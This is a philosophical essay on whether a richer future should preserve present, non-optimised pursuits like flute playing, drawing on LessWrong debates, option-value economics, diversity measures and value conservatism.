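# Should a good future keep the pursuits people value now?

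## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Many activities people value are poor ways to produce a result. A recording gives better music than an amateur on a wooden flute, a good restaurant serves a better dinner than most home kitchens, and an engine gets a small boat across a bay faster than a sail. People still do these things. If a future society far richer and more capable than today's had dropped them, would it be missing something? The question belongs to value theory, the branch of philosophy that asks what makes lives and states of affairs good, and it overlaps with the psychology of loss and an old literature on utopias.

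In this report, a pursuit is an activity that people do at least partly for its own sake, together with its skills, tools and company. A non-optimised pursuit is one that people value even though another method would give more output, comfort or pleasure. An option is something a person could do if she chose to, whether or not she ever does. The missing-option claim is that a future without an option people now value lacks something, even if that future is better overall.

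### The flute on LessWrong

The flute comes from *31 Laws of Fun*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 on LessWrong, the discussion site he founded about reasoning and the long-term future. It is a list of brief advice for authors and futurists trying to imagine a world where people might want to live. The tenth law starts from hunter-gatherers, who wove their own baskets, whittled their own flutes and played their own music. Yudkowsky would rather ask what a utopia's inhabitants could do for themselves, with their own brains and bodies "or tools they understand how to build". Imagined utopias tend instead to offer buttons that do more and more for people.

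Three years later Alicorn (2012), a member of the site, objected in *Local Ordinances of Fun*. She went through more than a dozen of the laws and found that many of them described a world she would not enjoy. She thought the tenth left out what people do for each other. Even in the ancestral band, people ate food that others had hunted and listened to music that others played. She might also want to play the flute now, when whittling one is on her schedule for "century seventeen". In a comment she added that a version of herself who had to live by her own strength would sing when she wanted music, because she did not yet find whittling interesting, and that this would be sad for her.

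Her other conditions are also homely. She wants comfort, plumbing in the bathroom, and people to tell her things when she asks. She does not want difficulties imposed for her own good, or changes to her mind that she did not ask for. She responds to the law in favour of pleasant surprises only with a scream. She argues that if the inhabitants of a designed world are denied something, they will know that somebody decided to deny it. A frightening utopia might be tolerable, she says, but it would be "terribly sad to have one that is disappointing".

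Her reading of the tenth law is harsh. Understanding how to build a tool is different from having to build it before using it, and one commenter, Vladimir Nesov, protested that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for anyone to enforce. The law itself also has some merit. A friend whose conversation Alicorn pasted into the thread said that for many people she knew, the worst thing in their lives was the awareness of not being good at much. Still, the objection has a point, because whittling flutes and playing them are different pursuits, and a person can love one and have no interest in the other. Donald Hobson, commenting years later, pointed out that someone might reasonably want to play a working flute after making one that sounds terrible.

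The reply that gives the question its present shape came from Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting as Zvi. He thought Alicorn's complaint was mostly loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, measured from her present abilities. He asked whether it would sound so bad to keep cooking as she does now when she might have eaten at "nine star restaurants", or to play an ordinary flute when she might have had a superior instrument from the future. Presumably it would not, since that is roughly her life today. By this argument, having only her voice seems dreadful to her because she is used to having a flute. Another commenter, AdeleneDawner, made the same argument about food: vegetables grown in actual dirt might disgust a person of the far future as much as eating bugs disgusts people now. Alicorn was not persuaded. She said she was not much interested in how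 "objectively bad" fifty years of eating bugs would be, and did not think eating them was a reasonable prerequisite for cooking.

In this exchange, nobody has replaced the flute with anything better. The flute is a modest thing that she already has, and a strict rule would make her wait for it. But Mowshowitz's examples can be extended. Suppose the superior instruments arrive, everybody gets one, and wooden flutes disappear. If loss aversion explains the dismay in the first story, it may explain the dismay in this one too. Or playing the flute may have given people something that the better instrument does not. Psychologists have ways to test whether the dismay comes from bias, but they would first need a clear account of what the flute player stands to lose.

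In the thread, Bugmaster suggested that a utopia should let people limit their own abilities whenever they like but never impose limits on them, and Alicorn agreed. Anyone who wanted to climb a mountain on foot could switch off her flying machine. Under Yudkowsky's seventeenth law in *31 Laws of Fun*, this is not enough, because a road that bypasses a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who diligently refuses to take the road. If he is right, home cooking changes once a machine can produce a perfect dinner, even for a cook who leaves the machine off. Alicorn would probably answer that this depends on the cook, since her post ends with the remark that she has never yet overestimated how much people differ.

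### Older complaints about perfect places

The unease is much older than the internet. In the lecture *What Makes a Life Significant* (1899), the American psychologist and philosopher William James described a week at Chautauqua, a lakeside summer resort in New York State devoted to education and wholesome recreation. It had lectures, music, sports and model schools, and no crime, poverty or drunkenness. He had gone for a day out of curiosity and was charmed into staying for the week. When he left, he was surprised to feel relieved at being back in the wicked world. He decided that Chautauqua had lacked the struggle and danger that could call for heroism. He went on to find plenty of heroism in ordinary manual labour, which he felt he had been overlooking. Chautauqua offered almost any respectable pursuit, but James missed having something at stake in them.

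Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that the trouble lies in describing utopia and that the idea itself may be sound. He wanted people to think about how good the long-run future could be, and noticed that nearly every attempt to describe it put them off. He thinks described utopias sound dull because the writer has taken out the conflict, and homogeneous because a concrete picture has to show a particular way of living, which will appeal to only a small fraction of people. He thinks they also sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily list, so an invented world, which is always less detailed than the real one, seems to lack something.

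This explanation is a serious rival to the missing-option claim. A reader who feels that a future without flutes lacks something may only be reacting to the lack of detail in the description, since a real society of that kind could contain thousands of pursuits that nobody has thought to describe. But the explanation works best where a description merely fails to mention flutes. If the story stipulates that they are gone, adding detail will not bring them back, and one still has to ask whether the rest of that future makes up for their absence.

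Karnofsky also tried to measure the effect. He showed several hundred people descriptions of utopias, some taken from existing writings and some his own, and none averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest score went to a world built around freedom, where people may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with others. That surprised him because the respondents were overwhelmingly left-leaning. A utopia he had written around government did very badly. Single features scored much higher than whole worlds. *Visualizing Utopia* reports that "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored 4.5 or higher.

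So people agree more readily about what to remove from the world than about what it should then be like. We can conclude little more from the ratings. The highest-rated description also included wealth, happiness and plenty of friends for everyone, which may have raised its score, and we can't tell from a rating of a whole world which pursuit, if any, a respondent felt was missing.

Karnofsky's own remedy is to line up possible futures from conservative (today's world without cancer) to radical (a world in which everyone feels maximum pleasure all the time). In one near the middle, artists can build a long simulated stretch of life that leads up to one brilliantly made and perfectly timed meal, and they call the result a "sandwich". Karnofsky designed this middle world to show people how they could keep most of what they like about their present lives, and he expects more radical futures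 to feel more alien. He finds it most plausible that each person will pick one of several such futures and be able to arrange to choose again later, which is close to what Alicorn was asking for. Alicorn has also written fiction about the future. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky recommends one of her stories but warns that it will sound like a utopia to some readers and a dystopia to others.

### Four ways to lose the flute

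James at Chautauqua and Alicorn waiting for century seventeen have different complaints. A pursuit can be lost in at least four ways, and arguments against one kind of loss often fail against another.

Someone can lose the option to pursue what they value. A flute player loses it if nobody makes flutes any more, if a law forbids them, or if getting one requires a task the player doesn't want to do. Even a temporary loss can matter, as it would to someone who wants to play this evening but can't start for a few centuries. If a designer removed the option on purpose, the designer is also to blame.

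A pursuit can lose its purpose even when people remain free to follow it. She can still play the flute whenever she likes, but everyone who might have listened can easily get better music. This is redundancy, where human effort is no longer needed to produce a result. Redundancy is a bigger problem for cooking than for the flute, because a home-cooked dinner also feeds people. *31 Laws of Fun* treats a version of the problem in its fourteenth law, on living beside vastly superior beings, and allows two solutions: keep such beings well away from human pursuits, or alter people's emotions so that they do not mind being unnecessary. James's complaint is also about redundancy, as are the worries of later writers, including George Orwell, about whether anything is worth doing by hand once a machine can do it.

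A pursuit can end because the skills and company it depends on die out. Flute playing needs people to teach the fingering and replace cracked instruments, and most players want others to play with. If those people leave one by one for something they like better, the practice ends without anyone having forbidden it, and each of them may have chosen sensibly. The option to play also shrinks, since a person who cannot find a teacher or a maker cannot simply choose to play. This loss comes from many separate choices, and a single decision is unlikely to reverse it.

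Finally, somebody can remove the wish itself through preference editing, which means deliberately changing what someone wants, by technology, drugs or upbringing, instead of giving them what they want. The flute, the teacher and the audience might all still be there, but she would no longer care. Nobody complains afterwards, so an observer can learn very little from the inhabitants' contentment about whether the change was good. Yudkowsky is wary of preference editing, and he advises in his twenty-third law changing the environment before changing minds, and preferring small changes to large ones. Alicorn thought he had broken his own rule one law earlier, where he imagines shifting the distributions of men's attributes and women's desires so that the two fit better. She says that in three minutes she listed alternatives that mostly leave minds alone, including perfect birth control, perfect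 privacy and better information.

### Three claims that come apart

"A good future would still have flutes" can mean that a future without them lacks something, that such a future is worse overall, or that someone has a duty to keep them. People shift between these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

A future with no flutes and no childhood cancer may well lack something, but hardly anyone would call it worse than the present. The missing-option claim is only that such a future lacks something. To show that it is worse overall, one also has to say how much the lost pursuit matters and how losses and gains add up. On a linear view, value grows without limit in proportion to the resources used well, so the loss of one pursuit soon becomes negligible beside the gains of a very large future. On a bounded view, the total value a future can have has an upper limit.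 Extra quantity adds less and less value as the limit gets closer, so a missing kind of good may matter more.

A duty is a claim about what particular people must do, and it does not follow from either of the other two. If a village dance dies out because the young prefer something else, one can regret that without thinking anybody had to stop it. Conversely, taking the flute from a woman who has played it for forty years might wrong her even if the replacement gave her more pleasure. Her attachment to it, a bond formed by living with a particular thing or practice, makes its loss painful. Some philosophers go further and defend value conservatism, the view that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when a somewhat better one could replace it. Critics suspect status quo bias, a preference for the present state because it is the present state. Any duty would probably weigh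 more under lock-in, when one set of values or institutions becomes fixed for a very long time, because later generations could not change their minds.

Once these claims are separated, the LessWrong exchange looks less like a direct disagreement. Alicorn is mainly complaining to a designer who would disallow things that somebody wants, and she does not discuss a world in which flutes faded away on their own. Mowshowitz answers that the result would not be so bad. He could be right about that even if the designer had no business imposing it.

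### What theories of wellbeing say about the flute

Whether the player herself loses anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, a division that Derek Parfit popularized in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life better for the person who lives it. At first sight, then, losing the flute matters only to the extent that it lowers her balance of pleasure over pain. If the new instrument gives her enough extra pleasure to outweigh any grief the change caused, she is better off. On this view, preference editing looks harmless and possibly kind, since it would spare her the grief. Some people accept this sort of conclusion. Mass_Driver, a commenter under Alicorn's post, said he would enter a machine that simulates an ideal life, without much hesitation,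 if it worked as advertised. A hedonist can still defend the flute, but only by showing that it produces pleasure the substitutes do not.

Preference theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This seems to make a stronger case for keeping the flute. If she wants to play it and cannot, she is worse off, however pleasant the alternative. If she wants the option to stay open, closing it also makes her worse off, even if she never plays. Much depends on what exactly she wants, since the better instrument would satisfy a wish for beautiful music but not a wish to play this flute. The case is weaker for people born after the last flute has gone, because they have no such wish to go unsatisfied. If someone's preferences are edited so that she no longer cares about the flute, they are all satisfied afterwards. But she may have wanted beforehand to remain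 someone who cares about it, and preference theorists disagree about whether an abandoned wish of that kind still counts.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. On this view, editing people so that they stop caring about achievement does not remove the loss, because they still lack it. It is less clear that the view gives a reason to keep playing the flute in particular. Standard lists do not include flute playing itself. It counts as an example of skill, or of making something beautiful with friends, and a different pursuit with as much skill and equally good company would seem to provide the same goods. To show that something was still lost, an objective-list theorist would have to find value in the variety of pursuits, or in the particular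 history of flute playing, beyond the general goods it serves.

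## Does a future without some present option lack something?

A future without wooden flutes obviously lacks an option that people have now. The missing-option claim is worth discussing only if it means that such a future lacks something valuable. Whether it does depends on why options are good to have, including options a person never takes up. Economists and philosophers give several answers, which lead to different conclusions about the flute.

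### If only the best option counts

Economists often value a set of options at the value of its best member. Suppose playing the flute is worth 6 to a certain woman and a new pursuit is worth 10. Her set of options is then worth 10 with or without the flute. On this account, an option adds nothing to a set that contains a better one. The missing-option claim would then be false of any pursuit to which everyone had a better alternative.

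But people rarely pick one pursuit and stay with it. She may prefer five evenings of the new pursuit and two of the flute to seven evenings of the new pursuit. She is then choosing among ways to fill a week, or a life, and the best of them includes the flute. So even on this account, losing the flute makes her worse off if the best life open to her includes it. That life probably doesn't include a fax machine, but this is much less obvious for music, cooking or boats, which people fit around other things.

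The account also assumes that removing one option doesn't change the others. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a starving person cannot fast, because fasting means going without food that one could have eaten. Similarly, a musician can choose a better instrument over the flute only if flutes still exist. I doubt this matters much for flutes, because few people care about having turned one down. It may matter more for someone who commits her whole life to one craft.

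### Not knowing what one will want

A diner who books a table for next month doesn't know what she will feel like eating, so she may prefer a restaurant with a long menu. Kreps (1979) formalized this kind of preference in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*. In his model, a person ranks "opportunity sets", from which she will later choose one thing. She considers a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it, and she may consider two sets combined strictly better than either one alone. That last preference is inconsistent with the best-member account, because the combined set has the same best member as the better of the two.

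Kreps proved that, with one further consistency condition, such a person behaves as if she had a list of tastes she might turn out to have. She values a set by what she would pick from it under each taste. With probabilities attached, the value of a set A is

V(A) = Σ p(s) × max u(x, s),

where s is a possible taste, p(s) is its probability, and max u(x, s) is the worth of the best thing in A to someone with that taste.

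Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the woman will prefer the new pursuit, in which case it will be worth 10 to her and the flute 6. There is a 0.1 probability that she will prefer the flute, in which case the flute will be worth 8 and the new pursuit 3. If she keeps both options, she will get 10 or 8, for an expected value of 9 + 0.8 = 9.8. The expected value is 9 + 0.3 = 9.3 with the new pursuit alone and 6.2 with the flute alone. Keeping the flute alongside the new pursuit therefore adds 0.5 to the expected value, even though there is a 0.9 probability that she will never play it.

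The 0.5 is the probability that she will want the flute (0.1) multiplied by what she would then lose without it (8 − 3). She should give up at most that much to keep the option open. If the new pursuit became a better substitute, worth 7 instead of 3 to her if she wanted the flute, the option would be worth only 0.1. If she were certain never to want the flute, the option would be worth nothing.

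We can also read the same numbers as describing a population. If one in ten people in a society of a million prefers the flute, its disappearance causes an average loss of 0.5 per person. But that average comes from 100,000 people losing 5 each while everyone else loses nothing, so it is a poor guide to what those 100,000 have to complain about.

Kreps's model gives a person a reason to keep the flute while she doesn't know her future tastes. Once she knows that she prefers the new pursuit and always will, that reason is gone, and by this reasoning her life lacks nothing without the flute. I think the model is therefore a better argument against throwing options away than for the claim that a future without the flute lacks something. Still, a long future contains many generations whose tastes nobody can know in advance, so the uncertainty would rarely disappear completely.

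The possible tastes may also be hard to list. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person knows that she may want something but cannot say what. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the analysis and showed that, if a richer set of choices can be observed, the list of possible future preferences is essentially unique. It also allowed for a person who prefers commitment in some contingencies and so sometimes chooses a smaller set over a larger one. For example, someone trying to learn the flute might well prefer a house without an effortless substitute for playing it.

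### Freedom to do no thing in particular

Perhaps options matter even when nobody will want them, because having them is part of being free. The political philosopher Ian Carter drew a distinction, now commonly used by philosophers and economists, between the specific and non-specific value of a liberty. As Michael Garnett explains it, the specific value is its value as a liberty to do a particular thing, such as practising a religion or crossing the street, and the non-specific value is its value simply as liberty. Money is similar, since a person can want more of it without having anything in mind to buy.

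Carter argued in *The Independent Value of Freedom* (1995) that freedom has value beyond that of the specific things it allows people to do. If people can't tell which freedoms will turn out to be useful, they have reason to want more freedom in general. Someone might also simply care about having a say over a wide area of her life. For either reason, taking away the flute removes a little valuable freedom, even from people who never play.

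This supports the missing-option claim, but in a form that won't satisfy many flute players, who usually mean the flute itself when they say that something is missing. If an option matters only because it is an option, any other of similar size can replace it. A rich future that dropped the flute and added a thousand new pursuits would then contain more freedom than the present, and the loss of the flute would be small compared with the gain.

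It is also hard to say what the intrinsic value of choice would be. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) proposed five conditions that should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake. He argued that they conflict, though each seems reasonable. One modest condition is that a set of options offers some valuable freedom if rational people may differ about which option is best. The flute and its replacement would pass this test, since some rational people would surely still pick the flute.

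The philosopher Gerald Dworkin doubted that more choice is always better. The usual argument is that an extra option can help a person and can't hurt her, since she doesn't have to take it. *Dworkin on Choice*, a page of course notes from Pomona College, records that he considered this false. In one of his cases, discussed in further notes from Pomona, new tests and laws allow parents to find out whether a fetus has a condition such as Down's syndrome and to end the pregnancy. Even for parents who would have had the child anyway, having the child is now a decision, and other people may hold them responsible for it.

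The machine that makes perfect dinners could put similar pressure on the home cook, who would now be choosing to serve her guests a worse dinner, and they would know it. But that pressure comes from adding the machine. Keeping a wooden flute available puts hardly any pressure on people who don't want to play it, so Dworkin's cases give us more reason to be careful about adding new pursuits than to drop old ones.

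### Having enough options

Perhaps people need enough options, and beyond that point one more or one fewer makes little difference. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life, one that a person shapes by her own choices, requires an adequate range of options. He gave two examples of people who lack this range. A man trapped in a pit for life has enough food but only trivial choices, which are when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so every decision she makes is about survival.

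Raz concluded that an adequate range of options must include large, lasting choices as well as small ones. It must let people use the various capacities that humans have a drive to use, and let them choose not to develop any one of those capacities. He thought variety matters more than number. Choosing among hundreds of identical houses in identical places, he remarked, is hardly a choice compared with choosing between a flat in town and a house in the suburbs.

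On Raz's account, an adequate range of options does not have to include any particular one. A society can lose both the flute and sailing and still offer an adequate range if other pursuits exercise the same capacities. The account therefore does not support the general claim that a future without some present option lacks something. It does imply that a future would be inadequate if people could choose from millions of entertainments but had no pursuits that required skill or a long commitment.

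Raz also observed that many options exist only where a society recognizes them. Anyone can look at birds, but a person can be a birdwatcher only in a society that recognizes birdwatching as an activity. By the same reasoning, keeping a flute in a museum with an instruction manual would preserve less of the option to play it than one might expect. Raz added that someone who still has adequate options can be harmed if others frustrate a project she has already taken up. This is a reason to protect a woman who has played the flute for forty years, but it doesn't apply to someone who might have started.

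*Do We Have Too Much Choice* challenges the view that expanding choice is an important goal only up to about the level that well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have now. It argues that further increases are possible and desirable. Even if that is correct, those increases could come entirely from new pursuits.

### Counting pursuits

Each of these accounts concerns what options do for a person who chooses among them. The missing-option claim could instead be about the world as a whole. When a language dies, people often feel that the world has become poorer, even if the last speakers' grandchildren are content with the language they have. Someone who thinks a future without the flute would lack something might say the same about pursuits. To examine that view, we need a way to say how much variety a world contains.

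The obvious method is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that one has to count if one accepts three plausible axioms. They were ranking sets by the freedom they offer, but the same reasoning works for variety:

- Two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither gives any choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
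- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more.

Together, these axioms imply that the freedom a set offers depends only on how many options it contains. By the first axiom, the flute alone and the piano alone offer equal freedom. By the third, they stay equal when sailing is added to each, so {flute, sailing} equals {piano, sailing}. The same step makes all the other pairs equal. By the second axiom, {flute, piano} offers more freedom than {flute}, so by the third, {flute, piano, sailing} offers more than {flute, sailing}. Any three options therefore offer more freedom than any two, and the same reasoning extends to sets of any size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting principle naive, and the result is best read as a warning about the axioms.

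Counting options ignores how similar they are. It gives a dark brown flute and a light brown flute the same score as a flute and a sailing boat, and it would rank a future with only a thousand shades of flute above one with nine hundred different pursuits. This problem comes from the third axiom. Adding the light flute to {sailing} adds something new, while adding it to {dark flute} adds almost nothing, so the same addition should not always have the same effect.

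*Diversity*, by Nehring and Puppe, describes a repair that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. Their method sorts the options into groups whose members are all similar to one another, and counts the smallest number of groups needed. The two flutes score 1, and the flute with the boat scores 2. The grouping can be arbitrary, however. Sailing a dinghy out to fish is similar both to racing it and to fishing from the bank, but those two are not much alike. The three pursuits need two groups, and sailing out to fish could go in either. The method also treats similarity as all or nothing, so it cannot reflect that a flute and a piano are more alike than a flute and a boat but still not the same pursuit.

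### Measuring what one pursuit adds

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, developed a measure that allows for degrees. They were interested in biodiversity and asked, among other things, whether economists could help Noah to work out his preferences. An attribute is any feature that an object may have, such as being a mammal. Each attribute gets a weight according to how much it matters. The diversity of a set is the sum of the weights of all attributes that at least one member of the set has:

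v(S) = Σ λ(A), summed over every attribute A that something in S possesses.

Each attribute counts once, however many members have it. In Nehring and Puppe's main example, whales and rhinos are mammals, and sharks are the only fish. Losing the whales would not remove the attribute "mammal", because rhinos also have it, but losing the sharks would remove "fish".

We can replace the animals with the flute, the piano and sailing. Suppose the flute and the piano share the feature of making music, which has a weight of 4. Each instrument also has features of its own, such as the use of the breath for the flute or the reach of ten fingers for the piano, with a total weight of 2. Sailing has features that neither instrument shares, including handling wind and water, with a total weight of 6. We invented these weights so that each pursuit is worth 6 by itself.

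| Pursuits that remain | Diversity | Loss compared with keeping all three |
|---|---|---|
| Flute, piano, sailing | 14 | 0 |
| Flute, sailing | 12 | 2 |
| Piano, sailing | 12 | 2 |
| Flute, piano | 8 | 6 |
| Sailing only | 6 | 8 |

Losing sailing removes three times as much value as losing the piano, although the two are equally valuable alone. Losing the flute lowers the total value by 2 if the piano survives, but by 6 if the piano has already gone, because music then disappears too. Nehring and Puppe prove that, in general, the larger the existing set, the less a new member can add to it.

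This is the clearest support I know of for a qualified claim that a future without some present option lacks something. A future without the flute lacks whatever only the flute had. That may be very little if people can still make music together with their breath on better instruments. The loss is larger if the flute was the last instrument an ordinary person could make with a knife, and we give that feature any weight. The measure doesn't determine which features deserve weight. Someone who thinks only the flute's sound matters will give its special features zero weight and find that nothing is missing.

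Choosing the weights also takes a lot of work. With n objects there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for each group of objects that might share something. That makes 7 for three pursuits and more than a million for twenty. Nehring and Puppe discuss reducing this number by assuming that the relevant attributes follow a pattern, such as a family tree. Pursuits don't fit a tree very well. Flute playing belongs with singing as a use of breath, with carving if the player makes her own instrument, and with dancing if she plays for dancers.

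The measure also gives a reason to consider which other options may disappear. In one of Nehring and Puppe's examples, a society can save either a rhino species or another species that has some fairly distant, plentiful relatives. Saving the second adds more diversity now, since other rhinos are still alive. But all the rhinos are endangered, and if the rest die out, the saved rhino species will be the only one with any of their features. A society that gives enough weight to the distant future should save the rhino. Similarly, a craft whose nearest relatives are also dying may deserve more attention than it seems to need today.

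Another question is how many people would have to keep a pursuit going for a future to count as having it. Under the basic measure, one flute player in a galaxy is enough. Nehring and Puppe contrast this with diversity as heterogeneity, under which repeatedly adding copies of the same thing makes a collection less diverse. They sketch a way to connect the two by asking what a visitor with limited time would come across. If 1 person in 100 has some attribute, a visitor who meets 10 people at random has about a 10% chance of meeting someone who has it, and a visitor who meets 100 has about a 63% chance. So a future might preserve every pursuit somewhere and still seem monotonous to nearly everyone living in it.

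None of this shows that variety is good. For simplicity, Nehring and Puppe's model of conservation policy counts the value of the surviving species separately from people's utility from consumption and adds the two. The flute player and her critics disagree about whether pursuits should also be counted separately, or matter only through the people who follow them.

### Variety as a way of finding out

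John Stuart Mill valued variety mainly for its benefits to people. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that different "experiments of living" are useful for the same reason as different opinions. People are fallible, and they can find out what a way of life is worth only if somebody tries it. He also thought that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. A man can't get a coat that fits, he wrote, unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from.

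Mill's second reason resembles Kreps's argument, but it relies on differences between people rather than uncertainty about one person's tastes. His first reason is new, and it favours new pursuits over old ones such as playing the flute, which people have tried for tens of thousands of years. A defender of the flute could answer that nobody has yet tried it among people who own better instruments and don't need to work, so the earlier results may not carry over. Even so, Mill wanted variety "while mankind are imperfect", and one might suppose that a sufficiently wise society would eventually learn enough to stop experimenting.

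Mill valued variety partly for its results, but he also thought that people who choose their own way of life develop faculties that imitation leaves unused, and he considered individuality itself part of wellbeing. So the variety of people matters as well as the variety of options. A society could keep every flute, boat and kitchen and still be uniform if everyone wanted to spend their evenings the same way. The economist Matthias Ammann has applied Nehring and Puppe's measure to sets of preferences, and on a measure of that kind, such a society would score very low, however many options it offered.

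### One best experience, repeated

The most extreme lack of variety would be a future with a single experience. Yudkowsky imagines one in *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay mainly about what would happen if something with only part of human values shaped the future. He describes a mind that shares almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds "a single highly optimized experience" and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lose almost all its value, even though the experience might be wonderful the first time. He thinks leaving out any one of several other values would be just as destructive, for example by producing a mind that enjoys the feeling of discovery without discovering anything.

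Eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky had tried to say what sort of repetition is bad. He thought that nobody should want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but that playing the same level of a video game forever is a waste. As MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, summarizes the point, changing the shade of the pixels doesn't make it a different game. Yudkowsky wants a steady stream of novelty somewhere between these extremes, with something new to learn in it. He doesn't think every intelligent being would want this, because an efficient optimizer would explore for a while and then keep repeating the best thing it had found. Humans happen to value novelty for its own sake, so they would have to pass that value on deliberately.

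We can learn little about the flute from the replayed experience, though many readers will agree that the replay would be a terrible use of the universe. The repeating mind has lost a whole dimension of value, while a future without flutes would lack only one item among perhaps millions. Yudkowsky says he has no problem with a galactic civilization full of pleasures he can't begin to empathize with and people whose lives he could never understand, and he would count it as a success. He argues for keeping the human interest in new and varied things, and a society that kept it might drop flutes because it had found so much else to do.

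His account of boredom may also be too narrow. Plenty of people bowl every Thursday for forty years, or play the same dozen tunes with the same friends, and don't want to move on. A flute player sometimes finds something new in a familiar tune, but much of what she likes about it may be its familiarity. So it is odd to defend traditional pursuits by appealing to novelty.

### The hedonist's reply

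A hedonist will say that variety is valuable only as a means to pleasure, because people get bored and need it to keep enjoying themselves. Jeremy Bentham wrote in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825) that, prejudice apart, the children's game of push-pin is as valuable as music and poetry, and more valuable if it gives more pleasure. By that standard, one experience repeated without boredom would be better than a varied life if it gave more pleasure.

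The hedonist can also explain why the repeated experience seems so bad. A reader who imagines it imagines herself getting sick of it, because it is hard to follow the story's stipulation that nobody gets sick of anything. *Against Against Boredom*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a practical version of that stipulation, in which people in an advanced enough world might edit boredom out of their lives.

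The post rejects this and offers a rough moral theory in support, based on an agent that chooses its actions to keep as many future states as possible within reach. The post argues that boredom pushes people towards this kind of life, so removing it would serve their feelings but not their wellbeing. It also points out that there is no need to edit out boredom if the world has enough interesting things, or the capacity for pain if nothing painful happens. I find this last point more persuasive than the theory. A hedonist will deny that wellbeing is anything apart from how life feels, and the number of reachable states seems a strange thing to care about, since many of them would be pointless or horrible. But the example of the painless world shows that a hedonist has no need to choose repetition unless it produces more pleasure than a varied life could.

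To test the disagreement, imagine two futures with exactly the same amount of pleasure. In one, everybody repeats a single perfect afternoon. In the other, people paint, argue, sail and bring up children. A strict hedonist has to call these equally good. I suspect most people would prefer the second, and if they would still prefer it after allowing for the way imagination can mislead them, they believe that variety has some value beyond its effect on experience. That value could be small. Some writers have proposed that too little diversity can ruin an otherwise good future, but the thought experiment is nowhere near enough to establish that much stronger claim.

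### No social world without loss

Even if variety matters and the flute contributes something no other pursuit can, a better future need not have kept it. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, argued that genuine goods can conflict. A person can't combine complete spontaneity with careful planning, and a society can't maximize both liberty and equality. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he wrote that some of the great goods "cannot live together", and that every choice between them may bring an irreparable loss. He thought this was a conceptual truth, so no amount of wealth or cleverness would change it.

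John Rawls applied the idea to whole societies. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he credited Berlin with the view that there is "no social world without loss". Every society's institutions and culture make some ways of life hard or impossible, and some of those ways of life realize important values in ways that nothing else does. Rawls was thinking of ways of life that fade in a free society because too few people take them up. He thought one could regret their loss without concluding that the society was unjust.

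Pursuits conflict in the same way. Some need solitude while others need a crowd, and a traditional fishing village and a marina may not fit into the same harbour. Some pursuits also depend on conditions that nobody should want to preserve. The courage of a lifeboat crew has its full meaning only where people drown. A world without drowning would lack that form of courage and be much better for it. Even very great abundance could not provide both a need for rescue and a world without drowning.

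So even the best possible future can lack something. The present lacks things too. Hardly anyone can now recite a long epic from memory or navigate by the stars, and few people conclude from this that the world has got worse overall. On any view that values variety for its own sake, I think a future without at least some of our present pursuits probably does lack something. But the same would be true of a future that kept the flute and, to make room for it, never developed something else. Anyone who criticizes a future for lacking the flute still has to show that people could have kept it without giving up anything better.

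## Is there reason to keep a valued pursuit when something better could replace it?

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen began to defend value conservatism, which he described as a bias. He denied that a good thing that already exists must be better than every possible replacement to deserve its place. If he was right, a defender of the flute doesn't have to prove that nothing better could replace it, even if pursuits compete for room.

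Suppose a dozen people in a harbour still build wooden boats by hand. Factories make faster and drier boats, but the builders don't mind. Then a new craft comes along that is better as a pursuit, because it takes slightly more skill, offers slightly better company, and produces slightly more beautiful things. The harbour has enough room and apprentices for only one craft. Does anyone have a reason to keep building boats?

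### Three ways of valuing what is already there

Cohen separated three ideas. A person can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, not only for the value in it. She can value something because of its special relation to her. She can also accept that some things are given, and that people should not shape everything to their own aims.

Love is the easiest example of valuing a particular person or thing. McPherson points out in *Existential Conservatism* that someone in love would not think another person with all his sweetheart's good qualities, or even better ones, would do just as well. Cohen's own example of a personal bond was a pencil eraser. Quigley (2024) recalls in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen was attached to the eraser even though he didn't consider it especially valuable.

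Cohen wrote least about accepting the given. He called an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane. He connected his own attitude with Jesus in the garden of Gethsemane, who asks God to spare him and then accepts God's will. McPherson thinks accepting the given underlies Cohen's other two ideas, because particular things and personal bonds are part of what people are given. He adds that people who regarded everything as open to choice would have nothing outside their own wills to care about, and so little reason to choose anything. A society that designed all its pursuits from scratch, and replaced each one as soon as it designed something better, would come close to what he fears.

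### The statue as a vessel

Most of Cohen's essay concerns particular things. In a passage quoted in Nebel's *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Cohen imagines someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make way for a somewhat better one. Cohen says this person wrongly treats the old statue as "a vessel of aesthetic value". She cared only about the beauty it contained.

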